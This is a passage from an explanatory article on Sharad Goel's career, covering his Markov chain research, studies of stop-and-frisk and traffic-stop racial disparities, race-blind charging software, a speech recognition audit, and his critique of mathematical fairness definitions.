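# Sharad Goel: career and work from Cornell mathematics to Harvard Kennedy School

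## How did a Cornell mathematician come to study public policy?

Sharad Goel is an applied mathematician and Professor of Public Policy at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. He works in computational social science, which uses large datasets and methods from computer science and statistics to study social questions. His best-known research tests whether police officers discriminate by race, and he also criticises attempts to define an algorithm's fairness with a mathematical formula. He founded and co-directs the Computational Policy Lab, a team of researchers and engineers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sharad Goel* page. His 2005 doctorate, by contrast, was about how long it takes before a random process's starting point no longer affects its later state.

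Most of the dates below come from Humantic AI's *Sharad Goel*, a third-party profile, so they are less reliable than the order of his positions.

| Period | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2005 | Cornell University | Graduate student |
| After 2005, dates uncertain | Stanford University | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2006–2007 | University of Southern California | Research fellow |
| 2007–2012 | Yahoo | Senior research scientist |
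| 2012–2014 | Microsoft Research, New York | Senior researcher |
| 2014–2021 | Stanford University | Assistant professor |
| Since 2021 | Harvard Kennedy School | Professor of Public Policy |

The sources don't make clear where Goel worked in the two years after his doctorate. In an interview for Harvard Kennedy School's *Faculty Focus*, the only postdoctoral post he mentions is at Stanford. Humantic AI places him in Southern California from August 2006 and leaves the preceding year blank. A Stanford post in 2005–06 would fill the gap, but that is a guess. His move from Yahoo to Microsoft has better support. The CV *Daniel Gray Goldstein* gives 2012 as the year Goldstein himself moved from the same Yahoo group to Microsoft's New York laboratory.

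### Mixing times

Goel studied mathematics as an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, then earned a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Cornell, according to his Harvard Kennedy School faculty page. His dissertation was titled *Estimating Mixing Times: Techniques and Applications*. His adviser was Laurent Saloff-Coste, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Sharad Chandra Goel.

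The dissertation's subject takes a little explaining. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Take two states, A and B, and suppose that at each step the process stays put with probability 0.9 and crosses over with probability 0.1. Start it in A. After one step it is still in A with probability 0.9. After two steps the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the process may have stayed twice or crossed twice. After $t$ steps it is

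$$P(\text{A after } t \text{ steps}) = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^t.$$

The 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities (the first is always 1). Each step multiplies the distance from an even split by 0.8, so the distance after $t$ steps is $0.5 \times 0.8^t$. This comes to 0.16 after five steps, 0.011 after 17 and 0.009 after 18. The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs before its state is almost independent of where it started. If "almost" means within 0.01 of an even split, this chain mixes in 18 steps.

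Scientists care about this because they often draw random samples by running a chain on a computer until its starting point no longer affects the result. If they stop too soon, the sample is biased towards the starting point. The eigenvalue is easy to work out for a chain with two states, but the full calculation is impossible when there are astronomically many, so mathematicians look for bounds instead.

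A standard bound uses the spectral gap, which is one minus the second eigenvalue, or 0.2 in the example. A small gap means slow mixing. But one number then has to stand for the whole run, and chains often move quickly at first and slowly later. A walker on a long, thin grid that wraps around at the edges spreads in two directions until it has covered the short side, and after that in only one. Goel, Montenegro and Tetali, in *Mixing Time Bounds via the Spectral Profile*, replaced the single number with a function, $\Lambda(r)$. Roughly, it gives the slowest rate at which probability leaks out of any set of states that holds at most a share $r$ of the long-run total. For a chain that moves in continuous time, they proved that

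$$\tau_\infty(\epsilon) \le \int_{4\pi_*}^{4/\epsilon} \frac{2\,dv}{v\,\Lambda(v)}.$$

Here $\tau_\infty(\epsilon)$ is the time until every state's probability is within a relative error $\epsilon$ of its long-run value, and $\pi_*$ is the long-run probability of the rarest state. Replacing $\Lambda(v)$ with the spectral gap $\lambda_1$ reduces the integral to $(2/\lambda_1)\log(1/\epsilon\pi_*)$, a familiar kind of bound. The new bound is never looser than this one, because $\Lambda(v)$ is never below the gap and can be far above it for small sets.

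How much tighter the bound is depends on the chain. Goel and colleagues calculated the improvement for Vicsek graphs, which are fractal trees. Earlier methods relied on conductance, a measure of how much probability flows out of a set. On the four-armed version of the graph, conductance gives a mixing time that grows as the diameter to the power 2.93, while the spectral profile gives the correct power, 2.46. The general bound is also close to the best possible. Kozma proved that on finite chains it is sharp up to a factor that grows as the logarithm of a logarithm, and Karimian Sichani and Smith (2024), in *On the Precision of the Spectral Profile Bound for the Mixing Time*, proved the analogous result for a later version that covers continuous states.

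Goel left mathematics long before he began studying public policy. He describes his work after Cornell as pure mathematics, but he went to New York because, as he told Harvard Kennedy School, he "just kind of burned out and wanted to try something new".

### A survey that behaves like a Markov chain

Goel continued to use his mathematical training at Yahoo. One of his first projects there, with the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik, concerned surveys of drug injectors, sex workers and other people at high risk of HIV. No list of such people exists, so researchers cannot draw an ordinary random sample. They can instead use respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit one another. Researchers start with a few people, often pay them to bring in acquaintances, and repeat the process until the sample is large enough.

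In *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Goel and Salganik (2009) treated people as the states of a Markov chain and each recruitment as a step. In the long run, such a chain visits people in proportion to their number of contacts, so someone with 40 contacts turns up four times as often as someone with ten. The estimator corrects for this by weighting each person's answer by one over their number of contacts. Under strong assumptions, this correction removes the bias as the sample grows, which was the basis for much of the enthusiasm for the method.

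To examine the variance, Goel and Salganik imagined a population in two equal groups whose members recruit within their own group 90% of the time. The sequence of recruits' groups is the two-state chain described above, with the same eigenvalue. After five recruitments, the chain is still about twice as likely to be in the group where it began as in the other. Each new participant therefore partly repeats information from the previous one, which increases the variance.

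What that costs depends on how closely the trait under study follows the group boundary. For a long chain with eigenvalue $\lambda$, their formula implies that the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample by a factor of about

$$1 + s\,\frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the share of the trait's variance that lies between the groups. If everyone in one group has the trait and nobody in the other does, $s$ is 1 and the factor is $(1+0.8)/(1-0.8) = 9$. Then 500 recruits carry the information of about 56 independent respondents. That is the worst case. In the authors' own example 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the infection, $s$ is only 1/16, and the factor drops to 1.5, so that 500 recruits are worth about 335.

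In real surveys, though, participants usually get three coupons each, in case some recruit nobody. The sample therefore grows as a bushy tree rather than one long chain, and many people sit only a few steps apart. Goel and Salganik simulated this using recruitment figures from a study in Tijuana and Ciudad Juárez and found that the factor rose from 1.5 to 3.7, so the 500 recruits were now worth 136. Larger samples also help less than one would hope. If everyone recruits exactly two others and the eigenvalue is 0.8, doubling the sample divides the variance by roughly 1.6 instead of 2.

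The 2009 paper also showed that weak ties between any two groups can inflate the error if their infection rates differ. In Belgrade, for example, street-based and agency-based sex workers had little contact with each other. Researchers had previously worried about weak ties between infected and healthy people.

These results came from a model with invented numbers. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) tested the method on 85 real networks for which they already knew the right answers. One was a network of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, centred on sex workers and drug injectors, and the other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. They simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people on each network. The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but they varied widely. Their median variance was 11 times that of a simple random sample in Colorado Springs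 and 5.9 times in the schools. All 91 real studies in a review had assumed a factor below 2.5 when planning their sample sizes. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time (median) in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools.

These numbers are much worse than those from the 2009 example, and they come from a simulation in which everyone recruits at random, agrees to take part and reports their contacts correctly. Goel and Salganik called it a best case for that reason. But one assumption may have made the results worse, because the simulation let the same person enter the sample repeatedly. Real surveys forbid this, which may push recruitment into new parts of the network. The warning still reached the people who run such surveys. The review *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* (2017) repeats it and concludes that studies need larger samples,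 though it describes all 85 networks as sex workers and drug users when 84 of them were schools.

### Web searches and lopsided polls

Yahoo also gave Goel data that no university had. Others had used Web searches to track things already under way, such as unemployment or flu. In *Predicting consumer behavior with Web search*, Goel, Hofman and colleagues (2010) tried to use the number of people searching for a film, video game or song to predict, days or weeks ahead, what the film would earn in its opening weekend, how many copies the game would sell in its first month and where the song would rank on Billboard's Hot 100 chart. Search counts predicted all three well.

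Then they asked what the searches added to information that was already available. For flu, the searches added little, because a simple model that forecast flu levels from recent flu levels did nearly as well without them. Goel, Hofman and Lahaie, with their co-authors, concluded that searches help mainly where other data are missing or where small gains matter. Goel explained the principle in *What Can Search Predict?*, a post on his blog, Messy Matters. Predicting with 97% accuracy whether it will be cloudy in Cold Bay, Alaska, takes no skill, because the town has ten sunny days a year and someone who says "cloudy" every morning does as well.

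At Microsoft Research he turned to another large and awkward source of data, polls of people who play on the company's Xbox console. The 2014 paper *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and others, appears in Academic Tree's *Sharad C. Goel* publication list. In a blog post in Messy Matters' *Tag Archive*, Goel introduced the problem of unrepresentative samples with the example of the magazine *Literary Digest*. In 1936 it collected more than two million replies to a mail-in poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, who lost the presidential election to Franklin Roosevelt. Even a large sample can mislead if the people who reply differ from the people who will vote, so a forecaster has to work out how they differ and adjust for it. Weighting drug injectors by their number of contacts is a similar adjustment.

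### "Precinct or Prejudice?"

The project that changed Goel's direction was, he says, only tangentially related to his day job. New York was then facing a federal class action over stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping pedestrians on suspicion and sometimes patting them down for weapons. Goel recalls being struck by a line in the judicial opinion, which he paraphrased for Harvard Kennedy School: people's rights "were likely being violated, but we'll never know how many". He set out to estimate the number.

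The opinion was almost certainly *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), which Goel later cited on this point. American law lets an officer stop someone only on "reasonable suspicion", which is more than a hunch but less than the probable cause needed for an arrest. An analysis in *Floyd* sorted the reasons officers had ticked on their forms, treating "furtive movements" alone as insufficient for a stop but "furtive movements" plus "high crime area" as sufficient. By that count, 5% of stops lacked a legal basis, and the judge thought the true figure was probably much higher.

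In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Goel, Rao and Shroff used records of 2.9 million stops between 2008 and 2012. For each stop, the officer had filled in a form giving the time, place, suspected crime, reasons for the stop and outcome. They concentrated on 760,502 stops in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon, and looked at whether the person had one. This directly tests the reason the officer gave, and it leaves less room for judgement than an arrest, which depends partly on the officer's discretion and may have nothing to do with the original suspicion.

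For each stop, they estimated the chance of finding a weapon from what the officer could have known beforehand. They used logistic regression, a standard way to turn a list of characteristics into a probability. The characteristics included the person's age, sex, race and build, the hour, the precinct, the type of location, the officer's stated reasons, and how often nearby stops had turned up weapons the year before, with closer stops counting for more. Pairing every characteristic with every other gave the model 7,705 variables. They fitted it to 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010, then tested it on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. Given one stop that produced a weapon and one that did not, the model assigned the first a higher probability 83% of the time. Its probabilities also matched the actual rates. For example, officers found weapons in about 5% of the stops where the model gave a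 5% chance.

Officers found a weapon in 3% of the later stops. In 43% of them the chance had been below 1% before the stop began, and in 19% it had been below half a percent. The weapons were mostly knives, and 95% of the stops had less than a 1% chance of turning up a gun. The figures differed sharply by race:

| Person stopped | Stops that found a weapon | Stops with less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
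| Black | 2.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 3.6% | 34% |
| White | 11% | 19% |

Across the whole city, the hit rate (the share of stops that found a weapon) was 4.5 times as high for white people as for black people. Officers therefore seem to have needed less evidence to stop a black person than a white one, but location explains part of the gap. Officers used the tactic most in high-crime neighbourhoods, where most residents were black or Hispanic, and they stopped everyone there on less evidence. Within the same precinct and type of location, the white hit rate was, on average, twice the black one.

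To adjust for everything else on the form, Goel and colleagues used the model to estimate, for each stop of a black person, the chance of finding a weapon if the person had been white and all other details were the same. The estimates averaged 3.8%, compared with the actual rate of 2.5%. The researchers interpreted the remaining gap as evidence of racial discrimination, but location mattered more. Among black people stopped in public housing, the hit rate was 1%. Changing their race to white in the model raised it to 1.3%, while keeping their race the same and moving the stop to the street raised it to 2%.

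The same probabilities could be used to make better stops. If officers had made only the 6% of weapon stops most likely to find a weapon, they would have recovered half of the weapons, and the top 58% of stops would have recovered 90%. Officers can't run a regression with thousands of terms on the street, so Goel and his coauthors simplified the model to a score: three points for a suspicious object, one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, one for a suspicious bulge, and none for "furtive movements". An officer adds up the points and stops the person only if the total reaches a threshold set for the area. This rule finds half of the weapons with 8% of the stops.

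Something like this experiment then happened in the city. After the court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the tactic, weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 fell by 88% from a year earlier, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. Officers had evidently cut many of the stops least likely to turn up a weapon. If the model had picked the same number of stops from the year-end pool, the expected hit rate would have been 17%.

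This supplies the number that the court thought nobody could know only if judges decide what probability amounts to reasonable suspicion. Forty-three per cent of the later stops is about 124,000 people stopped on less than a 1% chance, but no court has set a threshold, and Goel and colleagues left that question to judges. The forms are also a weak point. Officers fill them in after the stop, some follow a script to justify what they did, and some stops are never recorded. An officer may also have seen something that the form has no box for, in which case the model would put the chance too low. Goel and colleagues reply that the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons. That is a strong legal answer but a weaker statistical one, since a ticked box can stand for a good observation or a poor one.

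Police might object that stops deter people from carrying weapons even when officers find none. The study does not measure deterrence, and the authors answer that an effective tactic can still be illegal. The data also cannot distinguish prejudice from honest error, because an officer who wrongly believes that black people carry weapons more often will produce the same pattern as one who knowingly applies a lower standard to them.

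In a follow-up for lawyers, Goel, Perelman and Shroff urged courts to judge stops as a programme instead of one at a time, and to become more comfortable with statistical proof of discrimination. By then Goel was at Stanford, where he was assembling traffic-stop records from across the country and working on a flaw in comparisons of hit rates. Two groups' average hit rates can differ even when officers hold everyone to the same standard.

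## What did he build and find at Stanford?

Goel joined Stanford's Department of Management Science and Engineering as an assistant professor in 2014 and stayed until 2021. He also had courtesy appointments in computer science, sociology and the law school, according to a biography from ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University. At Stanford he began writing papers on algorithmic fairness and founded the Stanford Computational Policy Lab.

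The Computational Policy Lab existed by November 2018, when Goel and its deputy director, Alex Chohlas-Wood, published a study of traffic stops in Nashville. Its staff differed from that of a typical research group, which consists of a professor, doctoral students and postdocs. The credits for the lab's *Open Policing Project* list 16 people, including four data journalists, three engineers and three data scientists but only two doctoral students. This team produced papers, public datasets, software and tutorials, and ran a workshop for reporters. The Knight Foundation and the Hellman Fellows Fund supported the research on traffic stops, and the Nashville mayor's office commissioned the study there.

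### Why hit rates can mislead

Goel's study of stop-and-frisk in New York had relied partly on a form of the outcome test, which checks for bias by comparing how often searches of different groups find contraband. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea in the 1950s. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers searched its members on weaker evidence. Comparing search rates alone can't show this, because one group may carry contraband more often than the other.

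But the outcome test is also flawed. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Drivers in group A have a chance of either 5% or 75%, and drivers in group B have a chance of either 5% or 50%. Officers search everyone except the 5% drivers, so they find contraband in 75% of searches in group A and 50% in group B. The gap suggests bias against group B, even though officers applied the same 10% threshold to everyone. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because a hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, not just the people close to it, whom the threshold affects most.

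The error can also hide real bias or make it appear to run in the opposite direction. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, described two imaginary police forces with identical search and hit rates. Both search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and both search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. One force searches red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers who have at least a 35% chance, so it is harder on red drivers. The other uses thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so it is harder on blue drivers. Its hit rate for blue drivers is still higher because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart.

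Simoiu and her coauthors therefore developed the threshold test, a statistical model that estimates the level of suspicion at which officers search members of each group. The model reduces everything an officer notices to one number, $p$, the chance that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if $p$ reaches a threshold $t$, which depends on the driver's race and the police department. A search finds contraband with probability $p$. Among stopped drivers of each race in each department, $p$ has a distribution with average $\phi$ and a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how tightly the values cluster.

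That makes three unknowns for each combination of race and department, but the records supply only two facts, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 facts. To close the gap, the model assumes that

$$\operatorname{logit}(\phi_{rd}) = \phi_r + \phi_d, \qquad \log \lambda_{rd} = \lambda_r + \lambda_d,$$

where $r$ is the race, $d$ is the department and logit is the logarithm of the odds. In words, if one group's odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times another's in one department, they are 1.5 times as high in every department. This cuts the unknowns to 606 and leaves the thresholds free to vary. The model also pulls estimates for departments with little data towards the average. The main assumption is hard to check, because nobody knows what the drivers whom officers didn't search were carrying.

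Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments. They estimated the thresholds by running five Markov chains, each with 2,500 warm-up steps to remove the influence of its starting point. Goel had studied this problem in his dissertation.

| Driver's race | Stops with a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
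|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test shows only a small gap between black and white drivers, while the estimated threshold for black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Officers there found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white people. The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. One possible explanation is that stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed about half the time, so they can raise the average success rate for black drivers even if officers search other black drivers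 on little evidence. Goel and his co-authors favour this explanation but acknowledge that it is hard to be sure.

The direction of the result is more robust than its size. When they kept only searches based on probable cause, the thresholds became 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. A lower threshold can also have an innocent cause, such as officers suspecting more serious crimes when they search black drivers. The test also doesn't detect discrimination by officers who use race to estimate $p$ but apply the same threshold to everyone, although American law generally forbids this too.

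Practitioners also found the method difficult. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made the calculation more than 100 times faster, but *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) still called the need for statistical expertise a barrier to using the method.

### Collecting the country's traffic stops

American police stop more than 20 million drivers a year, but nobody had compiled the records. In 2015 Goel's team and Stanford's Computational Journalism Lab began requesting them from the states under public records laws. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) reported the first results. Thirty-one state patrols supplied 136 million records, but 11 sent data too poor for a comparison by race. That left 63.7 million stops in 20 states between 2011 and 2015.

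The team then added city police departments and more years. It has collected more than 200 million records and analysed nearly 100 million of them. The rest lacked essential details, such as the driver's race, or fell outside the study period.

Even the usable records needed correcting. Texas troopers had recorded many Hispanic drivers as white. The Texas records listed only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79% in Arizona. Pierson and colleagues used surnames to correct the Texas records and published their code and the original data so others could check decisions like this one. Reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* later used the lab's methods to examine stops in their city, and the police announced they would cut back on some stops.

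Police stopped black drivers more often than white drivers relative to their share of the population, but that comparison doesn't account for how much or how people drive. A better test compares stops made at the same time of evening in daylight and in darkness. At 7:15, for example, it is light in summer and dark in winter. If officers single out black drivers, black people should make up a larger share of stops when officers can see who is driving. In Texas, they made up about 25% of drivers stopped just before sunset and 20% just after dusk, according to NYU's *Black drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

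The people on the road in winter may differ from those in summer, so the team also looked only at the weeks around the clock changes, when the light at a given hour shifts overnight. In those weeks, the odds that a stopped driver was black were about 3% lower after dark for state patrols and 4% lower for city police. This is evidence of bias, but the average effect is much smaller than the Texas example suggests. It may be an underestimate, since street lamps let officers see drivers at night. Officers also notice broken tail lights more easily in the dark, so if black drivers have them more often, the extra stops would mask bias.

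The team used the threshold test to analyze searches. They estimated that city officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 10%, compared with 5% for black drivers and 4.6% for Hispanic drivers. State patrols had higher thresholds, but in the same order. These estimates cover only six city departments and eight state patrols, because the others had not recorded enough detail, so the evidence on searches is much less national than the size of the database implies.

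The records also show that searches fell sharply in Colorado and Washington after the two states legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012, while 12 states that kept it illegal saw no similar drop. About a third fewer drivers went through a search that found nothing. The gap in thresholds between white drivers and black or Hispanic drivers remained.

### Nashville's broken tail lights

In Nashville, Goel studied whether the stops were worth making at all. A local group, Gideon's Army, had published a report on racial disparities in 2016, and police shot and killed Jocques Clemmons in February 2017. The mayor's office then brought in the Policing Project at New York University, which worked with Goel's lab.

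In *An Analysis of the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's Traffic Stop Practices*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues (2018) counted about 246,000 stops in 2017, or roughly one for every two residents of driving age. Relative to population, police stopped black drivers 44% more often than white drivers. The gap was 24% for moving violations such as speeding and 68% for non-moving violations such as a broken tail light or expired registration.

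Police said they made more stops where there was more crime. This accounts for part of the gap, which shrinks from 68% to 37% for non-moving violations when one compares drivers within the same police zone. But that justifies the stops only if they reduce crime, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no sign that they did. Between 2014 and 2017, the stop rate fell by more than 40% while serious crime held steady.

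Something else, such as a growing economy, might have kept crime down over those years, so the researchers also compared individual weeks within some 2,000 small areas, adjusting for the previous week's crimes and stops. Weeks with more stops had slightly more crime. Traffic stops are unlikely to cause burglaries. Perhaps commanders sent officers where they expected trouble, which could also hide a real deterrent effect. The study therefore shows that the department had no good evidence for its policy, not that stops never prevent crime. Only 2.2% of stops for non-moving violations directly led to a custodial arrest or the discovery of contraband, compared with 16% of stops in which officers already suspected a crime.

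The report recommended far fewer stops for non-moving violations. According to WPLN News' *Nashville police report major drop in traffic stops*, traffic stops fell from 204,400 in 2018 to 55,667 in 2019 and then to about 31,520. The Computational Policy Lab says that serious crime did not rise as a result. The study does not explain the whole decline, because stops had been falling since 2012 and the department rewrote its training in 2018. A 2016 training slide for cadets on asking drivers for permission to search had included the instruction "GET A YES ANSWER". Police continued to stop and search black drivers more often than white drivers.

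A before-and-after comparison like this can show that no large crime wave followed, but not how much crime there would have been if the stops had continued. Crash statistics illustrate the difficulty. Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon (2026), in *Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions*, found that after stops fell steeply in three cities, fatal and serious-injury crashes increased in Minneapolis and Philadelphia but not significantly in Nashville. Such crashes also increased in Chicago and Saint Paul, where stops had changed less. The pandemic changed driving in the same period, and of the first three cities, only Nashville's data ended before it began. Nashville's stops have since begun to rise again, and council members and safety advocates have called for more enforcement, according to Ground News' *Nashville police increase traffic stops, sparking debate* (2025).

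### Hiding race from prosecutors

Goel considers Nashville's old policy discriminatory even if no officer acted out of prejudice. This kind of discrimination is called disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention race or another protected trait affects groups unequally. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait. Another of his projects, race-blind charging, addresses disparate treatment by prosecutors.

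After an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the person, often based on the police report. The report may state the person's race or hint at it through a name or a place. In a talk at Harvard Kennedy School, Goel explained how his team's software hides these clues before the prosecutor reads the report. It removes racial descriptions and physical details such as hair colour, and it replaces names with labels such as "victim 1". Each person keeps the same label throughout, so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. The software also uses context, hiding "black" in "black male" but leaving it in "black jacket", because the clothing may matter to the case.

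If officers mention race only when a suspect belongs to a minority, readers can tell from the blank left by masking that the suspect does. The team therefore asked people to guess race from the masked reports, and their guesses were little better than chance. The team also trained a second model to guess race. It did slightly better, but only about as well as one could do from the alleged offence alone, since police arrest different groups for different offences at different rates. Prosecutors have to know the alleged offence, so the masking was close to as good as it could be.

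These tests show that the software hides race, but not that prosecutors make different decisions when they use it. If race had not influenced their earlier decisions, hiding it would leave charging rates much the same. California lawmakers still adopted the idea, in a law that gave all district attorneys a couple of years to introduce race-blind charging. Goel said his team's work inspired the law.

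Masking also does not change disparate impact. Suppose black and white people in a town use marijuana equally, but police arrest 300 black people and 100 white people for possessing it, and the prosecutor charges everyone. Even if the reports hid each person's race, the prosecutor would still charge three times as many black people as white people. Only a change in the charging policy or the arrests would alter that.

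### Speech recognition in 2020

Software can also produce unequal results without being given anyone's race. In 2020 Goel and his colleagues published an audit of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They ran about 20 hours of recorded interviews with black and white speakers through the systems and compared the output with professional transcripts. Overall, the error rate was about twice as high for black speakers as for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap. Goel said a system with an error rate of around 20% is useful, but one with a rate of 30% or 40% is much less so.

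To find the cause, the researchers compared short phrases that black and white interviewees had said in identical words when answering the same questions about their families. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the black speakers' versions. Differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain that, so the fault probably lay in the acoustic model, the part that interprets sounds. Goel suspects that the companies had trained their models on too few recordings of black speakers, though the audit did not examine the training data. The audit tested the products of that time, so its figures are weak evidence of how accurate current ones are.

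Collecting more recordings of black speakers would be the obvious remedy, but it raises questions of privacy and consent. Goel objects when companies argue that they cannot discriminate because they do not record their customers' race. He thinks they should often collect that information despite the loss of privacy, because without it nobody can check whether their products work equally well for everyone.

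## Why does he object to mathematical definitions of fairness?

The speech recognition audit compared error rates for black and white speakers and treated the gap as a fault. That is reasonable for transcription, because a company can improve its service for black speakers without making it worse for white speakers. Goel thinks the same comparison misleads when an algorithm predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. A tool can estimate everyone's risk correctly and still wrongly flag more people in one group than in another.

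### The dispute over COMPAS

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), which Goel wrote with his student Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson, Avi Feller and the legal scholar Aziz Huq, addresses a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that the tool's false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but were rated as risky, was more than twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The tool's developers answered that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates.

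Both claims can be true at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, each defendant has either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, and a court detains anyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained (60% risk) | 50 | 20 |
| Detained who would not have reoffended | 20 | 8 |
| Released (20% risk) | 50 | 80 |
| Released who do not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 20/60 = 33% | 8/72 = 11% |

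The scores mean the same thing in both groups, and the court applies the same rule to everyone. Group A's false positive rate is still three times as high, because more of its members score above the cutoff.

The court could lower group A's rate to 11% by releasing about 33 of its 50 high-risk members, while detaining every high-risk member of group B. Or it could raise group B's rate to 33% by detaining 20 of its low-risk members, 16 of whom would have committed no crime. If the jail holds only 70 people, the best compromise is to release an average of 12.5 high-risk people from group A and detain 12.5 low-risk people from group B in their place. Both rates are then 25%, but the people released commit 31 crimes instead of 26. Each remedy treats equally risky people differently because of their group. The court could avoid that by detaining nobody, which makes both rates zero, or by getting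 better information about each person.

The 2017 paper proved a general version of this. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, and let $c$ be the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining that person gains $p - c$ on average, so the best rule is to detain everyone for whom $p$ is at least $c$, whatever their group. If the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates across groups, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group, and these thresholds will almost always differ.

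To see how much this matters in practice, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used records of 3,377 Broward County defendants. They trained their own risk model without race and considered rules that detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single threshold, the fairness requirements had these costs:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by people released |
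|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, because it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black people and 14% of white people. The paper calls the choice difficult and does not claim that public safety must always take priority, though it notes that American courts would probably view race-specific thresholds with great suspicion.

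The most serious objection is that the records show arrests, and police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct. A model trained on those arrests would then understate the risk from white defendants, even if its scores matched the records. Goel's own research on policing gives reason to take this concern seriously. Corbett-Davies and his coauthors reply that arrests for violent crime are less vulnerable to this bias, because their racial breakdown resembles what victims report and what offenders admit in surveys. That is a good reason to predict violent crime instead of drug offences. But the paper's evidence that COMPAS scores mean the same for both races (60% of white and 61% of black defendants who scored seven reoffended) counts arrests for any crime. Equalising false positive rates would not solve the problem either, since those rates depend on the same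 arrests.

A second difficulty is that one group can bear most of the mistakes. In the example, 20 of the 28 people whom the court wrongly detains belong to group A. Goel and Corbett-Davies later argued that violent crime mostly harms people close to the offender, so a defendant's community gets most of the benefit of detention as well as most of the harm. This helps to justify a common threshold for communities, but does little to justify it to the person in jail.

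### Three kinds of definition

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel extended the argument from COMPAS to most of the definitions of fairness then in use, which they sorted into three families.

One definition of fairness, which Goel and his coauthors call anti-classification, requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected trait such as race or sex. But the trait may help predict risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that ignores sex therefore holds women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

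The case for blindness is stronger when the trait adds little to a model's accuracy. Adding race to the 2017 model, for example, did not measurably improve it. Using race openly can also break the law or reduce trust in the courts, and Goel and his coauthors accept in a later version of the paper that avoiding these problems is sometimes worth the drawbacks of blindness. Goel uses blindness in his own charging software, but there it hides race from prosecutors who might be prejudiced, which is a different problem from an inaccurate risk score.

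**Classification parity.** This family requires some error measure, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel also include equal detention rates. Their objection is infra-marginality, the same problem that affects hit rates in police searches: the measures depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the standard that the court applies. Suppose society is willing to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent crime. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County would then take thresholds of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The preprint prints these the other way round, but its complaint that white defendants would face too strict a standard makes sense only in this order.)

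The false positive rate can also fall when nothing else improves. In the example above, if police arrested 60 more harmless members of group A and the court released them all, the group's rate would fall from 33% to 17%. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they could equalise the rates in Broward County by discarding information about black defendants until the model was barely better than chance at predicting who would reoffend. Which black defendants stayed in jail would then depend largely on chance rather than on the danger they posed.

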